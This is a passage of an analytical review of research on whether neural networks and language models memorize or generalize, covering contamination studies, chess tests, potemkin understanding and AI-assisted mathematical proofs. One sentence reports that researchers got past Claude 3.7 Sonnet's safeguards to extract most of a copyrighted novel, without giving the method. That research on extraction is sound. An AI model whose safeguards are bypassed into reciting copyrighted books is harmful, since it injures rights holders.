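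Their general method, which they call an inductive bias probe, examines how a network extends a few examples of a new task. The researchers choose the states that a network ought to recognize, such as positions on an Othello board, and give each state a random label. They train the network on a few labelled examples and look at its answers for other inputs, repeating this with many sets of labels. In the simplest case they compute two numbers:

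*R* = P(same answer, given two inputs with the same state)

*D* = 1 − P(same answer, given two inputs with different states)

Two sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that generalizes from the examples based on the board should give both sequences the same label, which makes *R* high. A network that gives the same answer to every input also has an *R* of 1, but its *D* is 0.

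Vafa and colleagues found that the Othello networks tended to group games by which moves were legal next, instead of by the whole board. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, because a network can compute the board to find the legal moves and still rely on the legal moves when it learns something new. The result on forces shows that a network can predict orbits accurately without having learned the underlying law. The orbit network may still have learned something general, since Kepler could predict orbits without Newton's law.

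In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the set-up caused much of the failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. When Liu and colleagues probed the published network, they could recover the positions only roughly, and a network that can't represent distance accurately can't compute a force that depends on it. They replaced the bins with ordinary coordinates and added noise to the training sequences, which made the network less sensitive to its own small errors. The new network fitted an ellipse and continued it when given a long record of past positions, but represented forces when given only the most recent ones.

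Newton's laws suggest why the length of the record matters. Over a short time step Δ*t*,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)²

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is relative to the Sun. A network that receives just the last two positions has hardly any curve to continue, so computing the acceleration becomes the natural way to predict.

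These experiments show that a transformer can learn to represent forces. They also support Vafa and colleagues' main point, because the network with the long record predicted orbits without representing forces. The designers supplied part of the answer, as with a network that receives *t*² for a falling stone, because restricting the network to the immediate past builds in something important about physics.

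### Patchworks and when they become rules

Language models learn arithmetic as a small part of predicting text, and they don't seem to use a single method. Freeborn cites a 2025 study by Nikankin and colleagues, *Arithmetic without algorithms*, which found that the models use a "bag of heuristics", many rules of thumb that each cover some cases, rather than memorized sums or the general rule. For example, a unit may respond when one of the numbers is in a certain range.

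Beckmann and Queloz give the example of Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 adding 36 and 59. One mechanism put the answer at about 92, another determined that it ended in 5, and a third that it ended in 95, which together give 95. The phrase "bag of heuristics" overstates how much this differs from the modulo-113 network, which also combined several partial results. Working out the last digit from the last digits of the two numbers is also a correct rule for every sum. But each of the network's five circles worked for every pair of numbers, while a rule of thumb about a range covers only some of them.

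Freeborn thinks that patchworks are normal. His fractured understanding hypothesis is that deep learning systems often do have systematic understanding, in his sense, but in pieces that don't join up into a few general principles. He describes five forms of this:

- The network's internal variables don't match the natural ones for the subject. A mild case is Othello-GPT's "mine" and "yours", which made the board hard to find for probes looking for black and white.
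- The network handles different cases with separate local rules, none of which follows from a more general principle.
- A small, irrelevant change moves an input into a different piece of the patchwork, and the answer changes.
- The network has learned a regularity that holds only in its training data, such as the link between boats and water.
- Information about different factors is mixed together across many units, so the network can't easily reuse one factor without the others.

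A model built from local pieces can still capture a property of the whole shape. Freeborn trained a small network on points in and around a doughnut shape. The surface it learned was made of flat facets but had exactly one hole, although the training data contained no explicit information about holes. Whether the network understands this is less clear. Freeborn's definition of understanding requires the system itself to derive the property, but separate software extracted the surface and counted the hole. He treats the extraction as part of the system in one footnote and as a tool of the investigator in another.

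Freeborn's *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* gives three reasons why patchworks are common. Flexible networks can fit the same data in many ways, most of which are not unified. Training works by small improvements, so it tends to find separate fixes before it finds what they have in common. And once the network fits the training data, its errors no longer drive it to reorganize. Freeborn concludes that a unified solution generally requires both some pressure towards simplicity, such as weight decay, and a simple regularity in the subject that the network can represent. He adds, more tentatively, that the form of the inputs may matter.

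The modulo-113 network met these conditions, but he argues that language models learning arithmetic did not, because nothing in their training specifically rewarded simplicity in arithmetic and because they receive numbers broken into fragments. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) proposes the more direct remedy of restricting a network's design so that it has less room to memorize, in the expectation that it will skip the long memorization phase.

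Freeborn's account fits grokking well but is less convincing as a general explanation. His comparison with language models changes the network size, task, data and number format at once, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Developers commonly train language models with weight decay too. Nanda and colleagues also saw no memorization phase in the curves when they provided enough data, so networks don't always find a patchwork first.

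He also warns that "a larger patchwork is still a patchwork", so adding parameters alone won't produce a unified rule. Wilson's evidence that larger networks often find more compressible solutions suggests that it might. The hypothesis is hard to test on large networks because, as Freeborn accepts, researchers can't yet tell a patchwork from a unified rule in most of them.

### Three tiers of understanding

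Beckmann and Queloz's account of understanding has three tiers, and for each there is an example in which an intervention changed the model's behaviour.

| Tier | What the model connects | Example | Result of the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of one thing | A direction in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures | With this direction greatly strengthened, the model described itself as the bridge |
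| State of the world | Different things, through facts | The board in Othello-GPT | Changing a disc changed the predicted moves |
| Principled | Many facts, through a rule | The modulo-113 network | Removing the frequencies ruined its answers |

The tiers, unlike Freeborn's definition, distinguish kinds of understanding. A single model can have mechanisms at every tier as well as others that involve no understanding, a combination Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix". When Claude 3.5 had to name Michael Jordan's sport, one pathway made every sport more likely, while another favoured basketball and suppressed the alternatives.

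Beckmann and Queloz cite an experiment by Merullo and colleagues, who removed the parts of a model that matter for only a few inputs. The model became worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically. This suggests that one part of a model can memorize while another generalizes.

Finding a rule inside a model doesn't show that the rule produced a particular answer. In experiments with syllogisms, researchers found a mechanism that tracks logical form, but other mechanisms that respond to an argument's content can overwhelm it. The models were less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises, such as that all vegetations are institutions, than a valid argument about apples and fruit.

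One can also object that the top tier demands too little. Beckmann and Queloz argue that the modulo-113 network meets the main conditions for explanatory understanding, because it relies on facts of geometry, brings many sums under one principle and extends to new sums. But a pocket calculator also applies a compact, correct rule to sums it has never done, and few people would say it understands arithmetic. They could reply that the network found its rule during training, while engineers built the calculator's rule in. They would then have to accept, as some philosophers do, that understanding depends partly on a system's history.

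## Testing released language models and searching their training data

Nanda and colleagues knew which 30 per cent of the sums their network had trained on, so they could test it on the rest. Outsiders can rarely do this with a released language model. Its training data may contain trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and most developers keep the data secret. Even when the data is available, a search for a question's exact wording can miss a paraphrase or a translation. So when a model answers correctly, nobody outside the company can be certain whether the question was new to it. Researchers therefore compare a model's answers to familiar and unfamiliar questions. For the few models with open training data, they can also search for the text an answer may have come from.

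### How much of a test is already online

Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, often happens by accident. A developer who collects text from the web may pick up the test itself or a site where students discuss it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* checks six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, for signs of contamination with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

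The researchers took nine questions from each subject, 513 in all, and searched the web for each one. They flagged a question if the search results contained its correct answer and more than 30 per cent of its eight-word sequences, and 13.8 per cent of the questions met this test. Those questions are easy to find online, but this doesn't show that any particular model trained on them. The researchers also estimated that contamination raises accuracy by about 4 percentage points. They calculated this by multiplying the accuracy, the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4 (0.74 × 0.138 × 0.4 = 0.04), so the estimate would be the same even if contamination had no effect.

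In a second experiment, GPT-4o reworded 100 other questions to describe their subjects indirectly instead of naming them. The six models' average accuracy fell 7 points, from 61.5 to 54.5 per cent. The paper's breakdown by subject should cover the same answers but gives an average drop of 11.5 points, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong. Only GPT-4o's accuracy did not fall, perhaps because it had written the new versions itself. The largest drops, of 19.8 points, were in law and ethics. The paper connects these drops to high contamination, but its evidence comes from neighbouring subjects such as accounting and philosophy.

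The paper's most striking figure comes from a fill-in test, in which the model showed signs of having memorized 72.5 per cent of the questions. The researchers hid either a wrong answer option or one word of the question and asked the model to restore it. They counted a question as memorized if the model got the word exactly right or reproduced at least half of the option. But a missing word is often obvious from context. Someone who has studied some economics could complete "a perfectly competitive ____" with "market". Even a hidden option can be easy to guess, for instance when the other three are "True, True", "True, False" and "False, False".

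DeepSeek-R1's results look like a scoring fault. It got 29.2 per cent of the original questions right, little better than guessing among four options, and never restored a hidden word exactly, although every other model did so at least half the time. The paper attributes this to a special "distributed" kind of memorization, but more likely R1 wrote out its reasoning before each answer. The extra text would have prevented exact matches, and it probably contained many of the right words, which would explain why R1 had the highest rate of partial matches. This makes the 72.5 per cent a poor estimate of how much of MMLU the models have memorized, though the 13.8 per cent is still a fair estimate of how much of it a simple search can find.

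### Changing a familiar question

Changing a question should show whether a model has stored the answer. In a simple school problem, Ana picks 20 pears on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, and the model has to give the total. If we change 30 to 37, a model that has only stored the answer 50 will get the new total wrong. A model that combines whatever numbers it finds can still get it right, but an irrelevant detail might mislead it. If we add to the original problem that five of Tuesday's pears were smaller than the rest, the answer is still 50, but a model that treats this detail as a cue to subtract will give 45.

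In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues built a test of this kind, GSM-Symbolic, by turning school maths problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. The models of the time did worse when only the numbers changed, and much worse when a problem contained an irrelevant detail. Those results no longer describe the best models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models groups of four closely related questions. In simple mathematics and symbol manipulation, the strongest model had a 98 per cent chance of answering all four versions correctly four times each. The questions differ from those in GSM-Symbolic, but the results make it hard to maintain that the best models fail at easy problems as soon as superficial details change.

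When a score does drop, memorization is only one possible reason. The rewritten question may be harder, as 27 × 38 is harder than 20 × 30. It may be ambiguous, or its listed answer may be wrong. On a test of 100 questions, chance alone can move the score by several points. A model may also be able to solve the original question without having memorized it, but lack the knowledge needed to solve the rewritten one. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) call this a knowledge gap in *Learned or Memorized?* and accept that their method can't distinguish it from memorization.

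Researchers tested eight models that write and analyse computer programs, on 19 sets of test problems. They changed each problem's input in small steps, either by rewording the instructions or by giving the variables random names. They measured sensitivity, the largest fall in a model's score from one step to the next. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3 give a sensitivity of 0.5. The measure is based on the idea that performance falls suddenly when a model relies on memorized text and gradually when it relies on a learned pattern. As an illustration, they had GPT-4o complete a Shakespeare poem and a recent BBC text while they corrupted the input. Its performance collapsed after small changes to the poem but declined slowly on the BBC text.

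The model StarCoder had a sensitivity of about 0.8 on a set of programming problems called APPS, far above the other models' scores. StarCoder's training data included APPS, so the method pointed to real contamination. But the data also included CodeContest, another of the test sets, and StarCoder's sensitivity on it was substantially lower. A low score therefore doesn't guarantee that a test was absent from the training data.

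The study's most surprising result was that the models had low sensitivity on two popular test sets, Defects4J and CVEFixes, which researchers had long suspected were contaminated. Sensitivity was only 0.2 to 0.4 on the first and below 0.1 on the second. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models have learned general patterns from these data, but concede that a model that has seen a program very many times might tolerate small changes to it without having learned anything more general. Low sensitivity can also have a simpler cause. The task in CVEFixes is to judge whether a program is insecure, and a model that gives the same verdict on every program will get the same score however many variables someone renames. A stable score also doesn't rule out a shortcut that works on every version of the question.

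Renaming variables can also lower a score for reasons unrelated to memorization. Human programmers use names such as "total" and "count" to work out what code is for, and random names remove those clues.

### Getting every version right

Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, designed Humanity's First Exam to measure reliability. It has 544 questions in 136 groups, each made up of an original and three variants. One question asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers put every question to each model six times, without tools, and used the results to estimate how often the model would get all 16 answers right if it were asked each of the four versions in a group four times.

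| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

The five best models averaged 86 per cent on the stricter measure. Some decline is inevitable because one wrong answer in a set of 16 makes the whole set count as wrong. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were scattered at random, a 97.8 per cent success rate would give it only a 70 per cent chance of getting 16 answers in a row right. Its actual score is much higher because its mistakes are concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall comes from questions a model never got right, and the other half from questions it got right only some of the time.

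Recalling a familiar puzzle explains few of the mistakes. An AI judge attributed 8 per cent of the wrong answers to the model solving the well-known version of a question or accepting a false premise. For example, if the boat in the puzzle of the wolf, the goat and the cabbage has room for everything, one crossing is enough, but a model that recalls the standard solution will answer seven. The judge attributed 73 per cent of wrong answers to misperceiving a picture, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction.

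The pattern within the groups is harder to interpret. Failing one question only weakly predicted that a model would fail the others in the same group, and different models often failed the same version. In one group, 15 of the 18 models got the same version wrong at least once, but models made few errors on the other three. Freeborn's patchwork could produce this pattern, since a small change can move an input into a different piece. But one picture may also have had more overlapping objects than the others.

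Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the exam doesn't measure how often these models fail at everyday tasks. It also doesn't show that people are more reliable. Individual human testers got 90.8 per cent of the original questions right, on one try each, and nobody tested them on the variants or on repeated tries. Someone who is right 90.8 per cent of the time, with mistakes scattered at random, would get four different questions all right only 68 per cent of the time. People and models do seem to find different things hard. Among the questions the researchers first considered, human testers did best on pictures and worst on mathematics and reasoning, roughly the reverse of the models' results.

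### Chess positions that nobody has played

The variants in Humanity's First Exam differ in wording and detail but not, by design, in how unfamiliar they are. Chess lets researchers vary familiarity without access to the training data, because databases record how often people have reached a given position. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) compared three groups of 500 positions. The familiar positions were openings that each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. For the intermediate ones, they played ten random legal moves for each side and discarded any position in the database. For the unfamiliar ones, they put the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

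They gave each position to the models as a line of text and asked for the best move. These are the shares of answers that broke the rules of chess or contained no usable move:

| Model | Familiar | Intermediate | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
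| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

(The models wrote each move in two notations. The GPT figures are for moves written as a starting square and a target square, and the others are for standard chess notation. For the GPT models, the pattern was the same in both.)

Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their best evidence that the models fail to generalize. A good move may be harder to find in an unfamiliar position, but the rules are the same in every position, so someone who knows them might take longer to find a legal move but shouldn't break the rules more often.

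This is a good argument, but their random placement of the pieces also changed how often the player to move was in check, from 0.4 per cent of the familiar positions to 54 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. A player in check must respond to it, which makes most other moves illegal. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 21.9 per cent of the unfamiliar positions where it was in check, but in fewer than 1 per cent of the others. It could apply most of the rules to boards unlike any in a real game, and nearly all its failures came from failing to notice or answer a check. The models with little or no reasoning had a broader problem. Even when positions with a check are excluded, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves rose from 32.7 per cent in the intermediate group to 51.7 per cent in the unfamiliar one.

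Claude's figure also needs an adjustment. The researchers limited its answers to 1,024 tokens, and it reached that limit on 200 of the 500 unfamiliar positions because it began by reasoning in prose instead of giving the move in the required format. Without those answers, its rate is 54.3 per cent, still far above its rate in familiar positions, although the positions it finished may have been easier than average.

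Pleiss and colleagues scored each move by how much it worsened the player's position, as judged by a strong chess program. They measured the loss in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 lost an average of 12 centipawns a move in familiar positions and 299 in unfamiliar ones, which is about the value of a knight. But the positions also differ in difficulty. Leela Chess Zero, a specialized program that learned by playing against itself, lost an average of between 4 and 54 centipawns a move, depending on which of the three groups the positions came from.

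They also conclude that step-by-step reasoning mainly amplifies memorization, because each extra token reduced GPT-5's losses by a smaller percentage in unfamiliar positions. Their figures don't support this well. Moderate reasoning cut the average loss by 77 per cent in familiar positions and by 65 per cent in unfamiliar ones. The gain per token looks so different mostly because GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens on a familiar position and 17,000 on an unfamiliar one. Unfamiliar positions gave it more to work out, and the extra reasoning cut its rate of illegal moves in them from 65 per cent to 12 per cent.

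Nobody tested people on the same positions. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment in which expert and novice players almost never made mistakes detecting checks, even in an unfamiliar notation. But that task was simpler than choosing a legal move on a full board. A person who had to read the position from a line of text, without a board, might miss some checks too. The models are also at least a generation older than the best ones in Humanity's First Exam.

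### Explaining a concept and then misapplying it

A model's answers can also be inconsistent in ways that a person's normally wouldn't be. In an example from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. When it had to fill a gap in an ABAB poem, it chose a word that didn't rhyme, then correctly judged that the word didn't rhyme. They call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that supposedly impressed visitors to the Russian countryside.

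Mancoridis and colleagues theorize that a short exam can test a person because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions reveal the mistake. They call a set of questions a keystone if no person could answer all of them correctly while misunderstanding the concept. If language models can misunderstand in ways that people don't, a model might answer every question in a keystone correctly and still not understand the concept.

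To see how often this happens, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2 per cent of the definitions right. The researchers then tested whether each model could use the concepts it had defined correctly. The "potemkin rate" was 0.55 for deciding whether something was an example of the concept, 0.40 for producing an example, and 0.40 for editing a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. Guessing would be right half the time on the first task, so the researchers doubled its error rate to make 1 equivalent to guessing. The rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models misclassified about 28 per cent of the examples.

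One reader objected in an online discussion that doubling the figure makes the problem look worse than it is. The reader also said the theory is wrong about people, since students often memorize a definition well enough to pass an exam but can't apply it. The researchers treat a correct definition as a keystone, but they didn't test whether people who can define these concepts can also use them. They reply that their examples include mistakes that no one who understood the concept would make, and that requiring some correct classifications as well as the definition improved the models' later performance only modestly.

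It's hard to say how bad a 40 per cent failure rate is without a human comparison. Some of the tasks were difficult. One was to construct a game in which the players' best strategies involve choosing at random with specified probabilities, and plenty of people who can define such an equilibrium couldn't construct one when asked. Another was to decide whether the author of a Reddit post showed a bias such as "naive cynicism", and the right answer was the majority view of three experts. Each model had only one attempt per concept at producing an example, so a single slip counted as a failure to understand.

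Another experiment checked each model for consistency with itself, so it needed no human comparison. Each model produced examples and non-examples of a concept, then classified them in a separate conversation. GPT-4o's classifications contradicted its earlier answers about 32 per cent of the time, compared with less than 2 per cent for o3-mini, a model trained to reason step by step. This incoherence therefore isn't common to all language models. However, the experiment didn't measure correctness, so o3-mini might have consistently misunderstood some concepts.

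The study is good evidence that a model can define a concept correctly without being able to use it. Memorization would be a natural explanation, since definitions of a haiku are common on the web, but the study doesn't show that the models had memorized the definitions. Testing that would require access to the training data.

### Searching for the text behind an answer

The clearest sign that a model has stored a passage is that it can recite it. A tester supplies the opening and checks whether the model continues word for word. A long match can't be luck, because if each of the next 50 words had a one in ten chance of being right, the chance of getting them all would be one in 10<sup>50</sup>. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues bypassed the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got it to reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter book. GPT-4.1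 produced only about 4 per cent of the book before it refused to continue. It may still have stored the rest, so failing to extract a text doesn't rule out memorization.

It is also no help with short answers. A model that answers "Canberra" might be repeating a particular sentence or drawing on thousands of them. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, therefore defined distributional memorization, which measures how closely a model's probabilities follow the frequencies of phrases in its training data. They matched phrases in each question with related phrases in its answer and calculated

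(documents that contain both phrases) / (occurrences of the question phrase)

If "capital of Australia" occurs 1,000 times in the training data and 600 documents contain both that phrase and "Canberra", the ratio is 0.6. Distributional memorization is the rank correlation between these ratios and the probabilities that the model gave to the same answer phrases. It is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated.

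Searching a model's training data requires open access to that data, so the main tests used Pythia, a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters, trained on a public text collection called the Pile.

| Task | Distributional memorization | Change in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | Strongest, with correlations above 0.35 | Increases |
| MMLU, questions that depend on knowledge | Weaker, with correlations above 0.25 | Decreases |
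| MMLU, questions that depend on reasoning | Generally weaker still | Decreases |
| Translation | Not statistically significant | More phrase pairs that never occur together in the training data |
| School maths problems | Not statistically significant | Probabilities agree less with the frequencies |

Wang and colleagues conclude that language models rely on memorization for factual questions and on generalization for reasoning. The claim about factual questions is plausible, since a model probably stores a fact more reliably if the fact appears more often in its training data. It is also not much of a criticism, because no rule would give the capital of Australia.

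The second half is less well supported, because they define generalization as the opposite of distributional memorization. A model that guessed at random would show no correlation with the training data, so it would count as generalizing perfectly. This is a problem for the maths result, since the Pythia models solved fewer than 5 per cent of those problems. The translation result is better evidence, because larger models translated better and also produced more phrase pairs absent from the training data. This suggests that they had learned something about translating beyond which phrases tend to occur together.

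The most informative study of this kind, by Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), traces individual answers to individual training documents. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they used influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if a given document had counted for more or less in training. This method is close to Feldman's leave-one-out score but uses an approximation instead of retraining. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions.

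If a model looks up the answers to mathematical questions, the documents that contain those answers should rank among the most influential. For factual questions, the answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55 per cent of those put to the smaller model and 30 per cent of those put to the larger one. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4 per cent and zero. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found documents in the sample that contained individual steps, such as 7 − 4 = 3 for the question (7 − 4) × 7, but ranked outside the top 500.

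The documents that did rank highly often showed how to do the calculation. For questions about the slope of a line through two points, they included a piece of JavaScript code and a textbook exercise with the formula

slope = (*y*₂ − *y*₁) / (*x*₂ − *x*₁)

For the larger model, documents that explained this procedure were among the 100 most influential for all 20 slope questions. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the questions used different numbers. Factual questions mostly showed no such pattern, and neither did control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning. Ruis and colleagues infer that the models had learned a general procedure from documents that describe or use it.

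The researchers acknowledge that the 5 million documents are a small sample of the training data, so the documents that supplied the answers might lie outside it. They think this unlikely, because the influential documents were clearly relevant and a model would hardly need rare documents to subtract small numbers. The study also leaves out the later training that taught the models to follow instructions, and it covers only simple kinds of mathematics that the models could do at least 80 per cent of the time.

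Within those limits, the study is strong evidence against the view that language models answer every question by retrieving a stored answer. The models resemble a student who learns the slope formula from a textbook and applies it to new numbers. They hadn't discovered the formula themselves, since their training data contained many explanations of it.

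## Problems whose answers nobody had published

Language models can calculate a slope because their training data includes instructions for it. No published document contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis until November 2026, when a mathematician working with an AI system proved it. A model that solves an open problem can't be reciting a published solution, so nobody has to search trillions of training tokens for one. The proof matters here because most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, and a model that merely called it true would have been repeating them.

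A new answer doesn't always require a new method. The product of two random 30-digit numbers has almost certainly never been published, but a simple program can compute it. So when a system solves an open problem, it may have recombined known methods or gone beyond them. Finding out which requires comparing the solution with earlier work.

### From Erdős to Riemann

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a general-purpose reasoning model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), no language model had solved even a fairly famous problem before. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites a July article about the disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, as well as ten results that OpenAI published in August. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and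 in October it released 706 results at once.

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where the zeta function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given size. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the hypothesis with Claude. He published 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the next day independent mathematicians reported that several checking programs had confirmed the proof.

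Williams quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that he expected a proof to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that had seemed unrelated. These would support different conclusions about AI, because a new connection is a recombination, however difficult it was to find, while a new type of mathematics would be hard to describe as one.

Nobody can yet say which of the two the proof of the Riemann hypothesis contains. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), and he didn't publish it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his own account, which offers some evidence for each side. The argument builds on one that Stepanov used for an easier version of the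 problem, and Alpöge says he guided the work to the right setting. Claude then made dozens of suggestions that astonished him. One was to apply a certain construction about √*X* times in a row when adding up a quantity over the numbers up to *X*, or about 1,000 times for the first million numbers. Until mathematicians have worked through the proof, the Erdős result is better evidence, because experts have already examined it in detail.

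### What was new in the unit distance proof

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points on a flat page can be exactly one unit apart. His best arrangement was a square grid with carefully chosen spacing. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². If the spacing is 1/√65, Pythagoras's theorem puts 16 other points exactly one unit from each point that isn't near the edge. One reaches them by going 1 step in one direction and 8 in the other, or 4 and 7. Larger grids allow more such neighbours, but the number grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that the number of pairs is at most

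*n*<sup>1+*δ*</sup>, where *δ* shrinks to zero as *n* grows

OpenAI's model found arrangements, with *n* as large as one likes, in which *δ* never falls below a fixed positive number.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) contains a shorter version of the proof and comments on it from nine mathematicians. The proof treats each grid point as a number *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. These numbers belong to a number field, a system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. A field's degree is the number of ordinary fractions needed to specify one of its numbers, so the field containing *a* + *bi* has degree two. Numbers from fields of higher degree can also supply points on the page.

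Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains why people missed the construction. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to choose another field and take larger and larger numbers from it. Every field then gives the same growth rate as Erdős's grid, so the choice of field seems not to matter. The model instead kept the size of the numbers fixed and let the field's degree grow.

Suppose each step up in degree multiplies the number of points by 1,000 and the number of neighbours per point by 2. (These figures are invented.) After *f* steps there are 1,000*ᶠ* points with 2*ᶠ* neighbours each, and

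2*ᶠ* ≈ (1,000*ᶠ*)<sup>0.1</sup>

for every *f*, so *δ* stays at about 0.1. In the mathematicians' shortened proof *δ* is only about 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup>. Sawin later raised it above 0.014, but any fixed positive number is enough to refute the conjecture.

Most of the ingredients were already in print:

| Ingredient | Earlier work |
|---|---|
| Treating grid points as numbers in a field | Implicit in Erdős's grid |
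| A counting argument that produces many numbers of length 1 | Ellenberg and Venkatesh used a similar one for another purpose |
| An endless tower of fields whose numbers don't become too sparse | Golod and Shafarevich; Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna proved a stronger version |
| Using such towers to build codes and pack spheres | Lenstra; Litsyn and Tsfasman |
| Letting the degree grow without limit in this problem | None; this was the model's step |

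The model produced the mathematics, including the central idea, in one attempt, and people then improved the write-up with Codex, an OpenAI tool. After reading the proof, Sawin realized that a single prime number was enough where the model had used several, and the group replaced a step that they call "unnecessarily subtle". They also checked the argument and traced its ideas to earlier work, which the model's paper had not done properly. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, points out that readers would assume a human author who left out those references didn't know the earlier work, whereas a language model is "in some sense 'familiar'" with all of it. Victor Wang thinks the model's written reasoning probably shows that it used the papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna.

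The mathematicians disagree about how original the remaining step was. Arul Shankar thinks the proof shows that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Wood believes that the nine would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier to look for one. But nobody had a reason to do so, since most experts believed the conjecture. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from number fields. He thought of letting the degree grow, but found the prospect "very scary" because such attempts take a long time and often fail. He warns that a finished proof always looks more obvious than it was.

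*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a team of agents, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, that worked on the same problem without internet access after OpenAI announced its result. The agents produced a 22-page draft with the same central approach as OpenAI's model. This suggests that OpenAI's model wasn't just lucky. But a model without internet access still has what it learned in training, so the agents' work was independent only if their training data predate the announcement and their instructions gave no hint of the answer.

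### Measuring the distance from known work

Timothy Gowers, also one of the nine, offers a way to measure how far a proof is from what experts already know. Imagine giving an expert hints until the expert can complete the proof. If the shortest sufficient list of hints takes *k* bits to write down, and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty is roughly

2*ᵏ* + *t*

The first term is there because an expert without the hints could try every possible list of that length. There are about a thousand possible lists for 10 bits of hints and about a million for 20 bits.

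For the unit distance problem, Gowers suggests that the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalize Erdős's grid, and to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. He says the first hint should count for more than one bit, although it only chooses between proof and disproof, because it was so surprising. If experts gave the conjecture a 5 per cent chance of being false, being told to disprove it would provide log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits, of information. He still guesses that the whole list is fairly short, and suspects that a related theorem by Larry Guth and Nets Katz, which brought unexpected tools into the subject, would have needed a much longer one.

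This is more informative than asking whether the proof interpolates or extrapolates, since mathematical ideas have no given coordinates. It also explains how a system could beat experts without deeper insight, by trying far more hints than a person has time for. But the measure depends on the expert, since someone who knows about towers of fields needs fewer hints than a geometer who has never encountered them. Nobody has calculated *k* for a real proof.

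Success on an open problem also gives little information about how often a system succeeds. Wood notes that the published proof leaves out the times an AI claimed to have one and was wrong. Daniel Litt adds that the best autonomous results so far have come from running models through long lists of problems and keeping those they solve. A low success rate wouldn't mean the successes were recall, but it would matter for predicting the next result.

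### Learning a game without instructions

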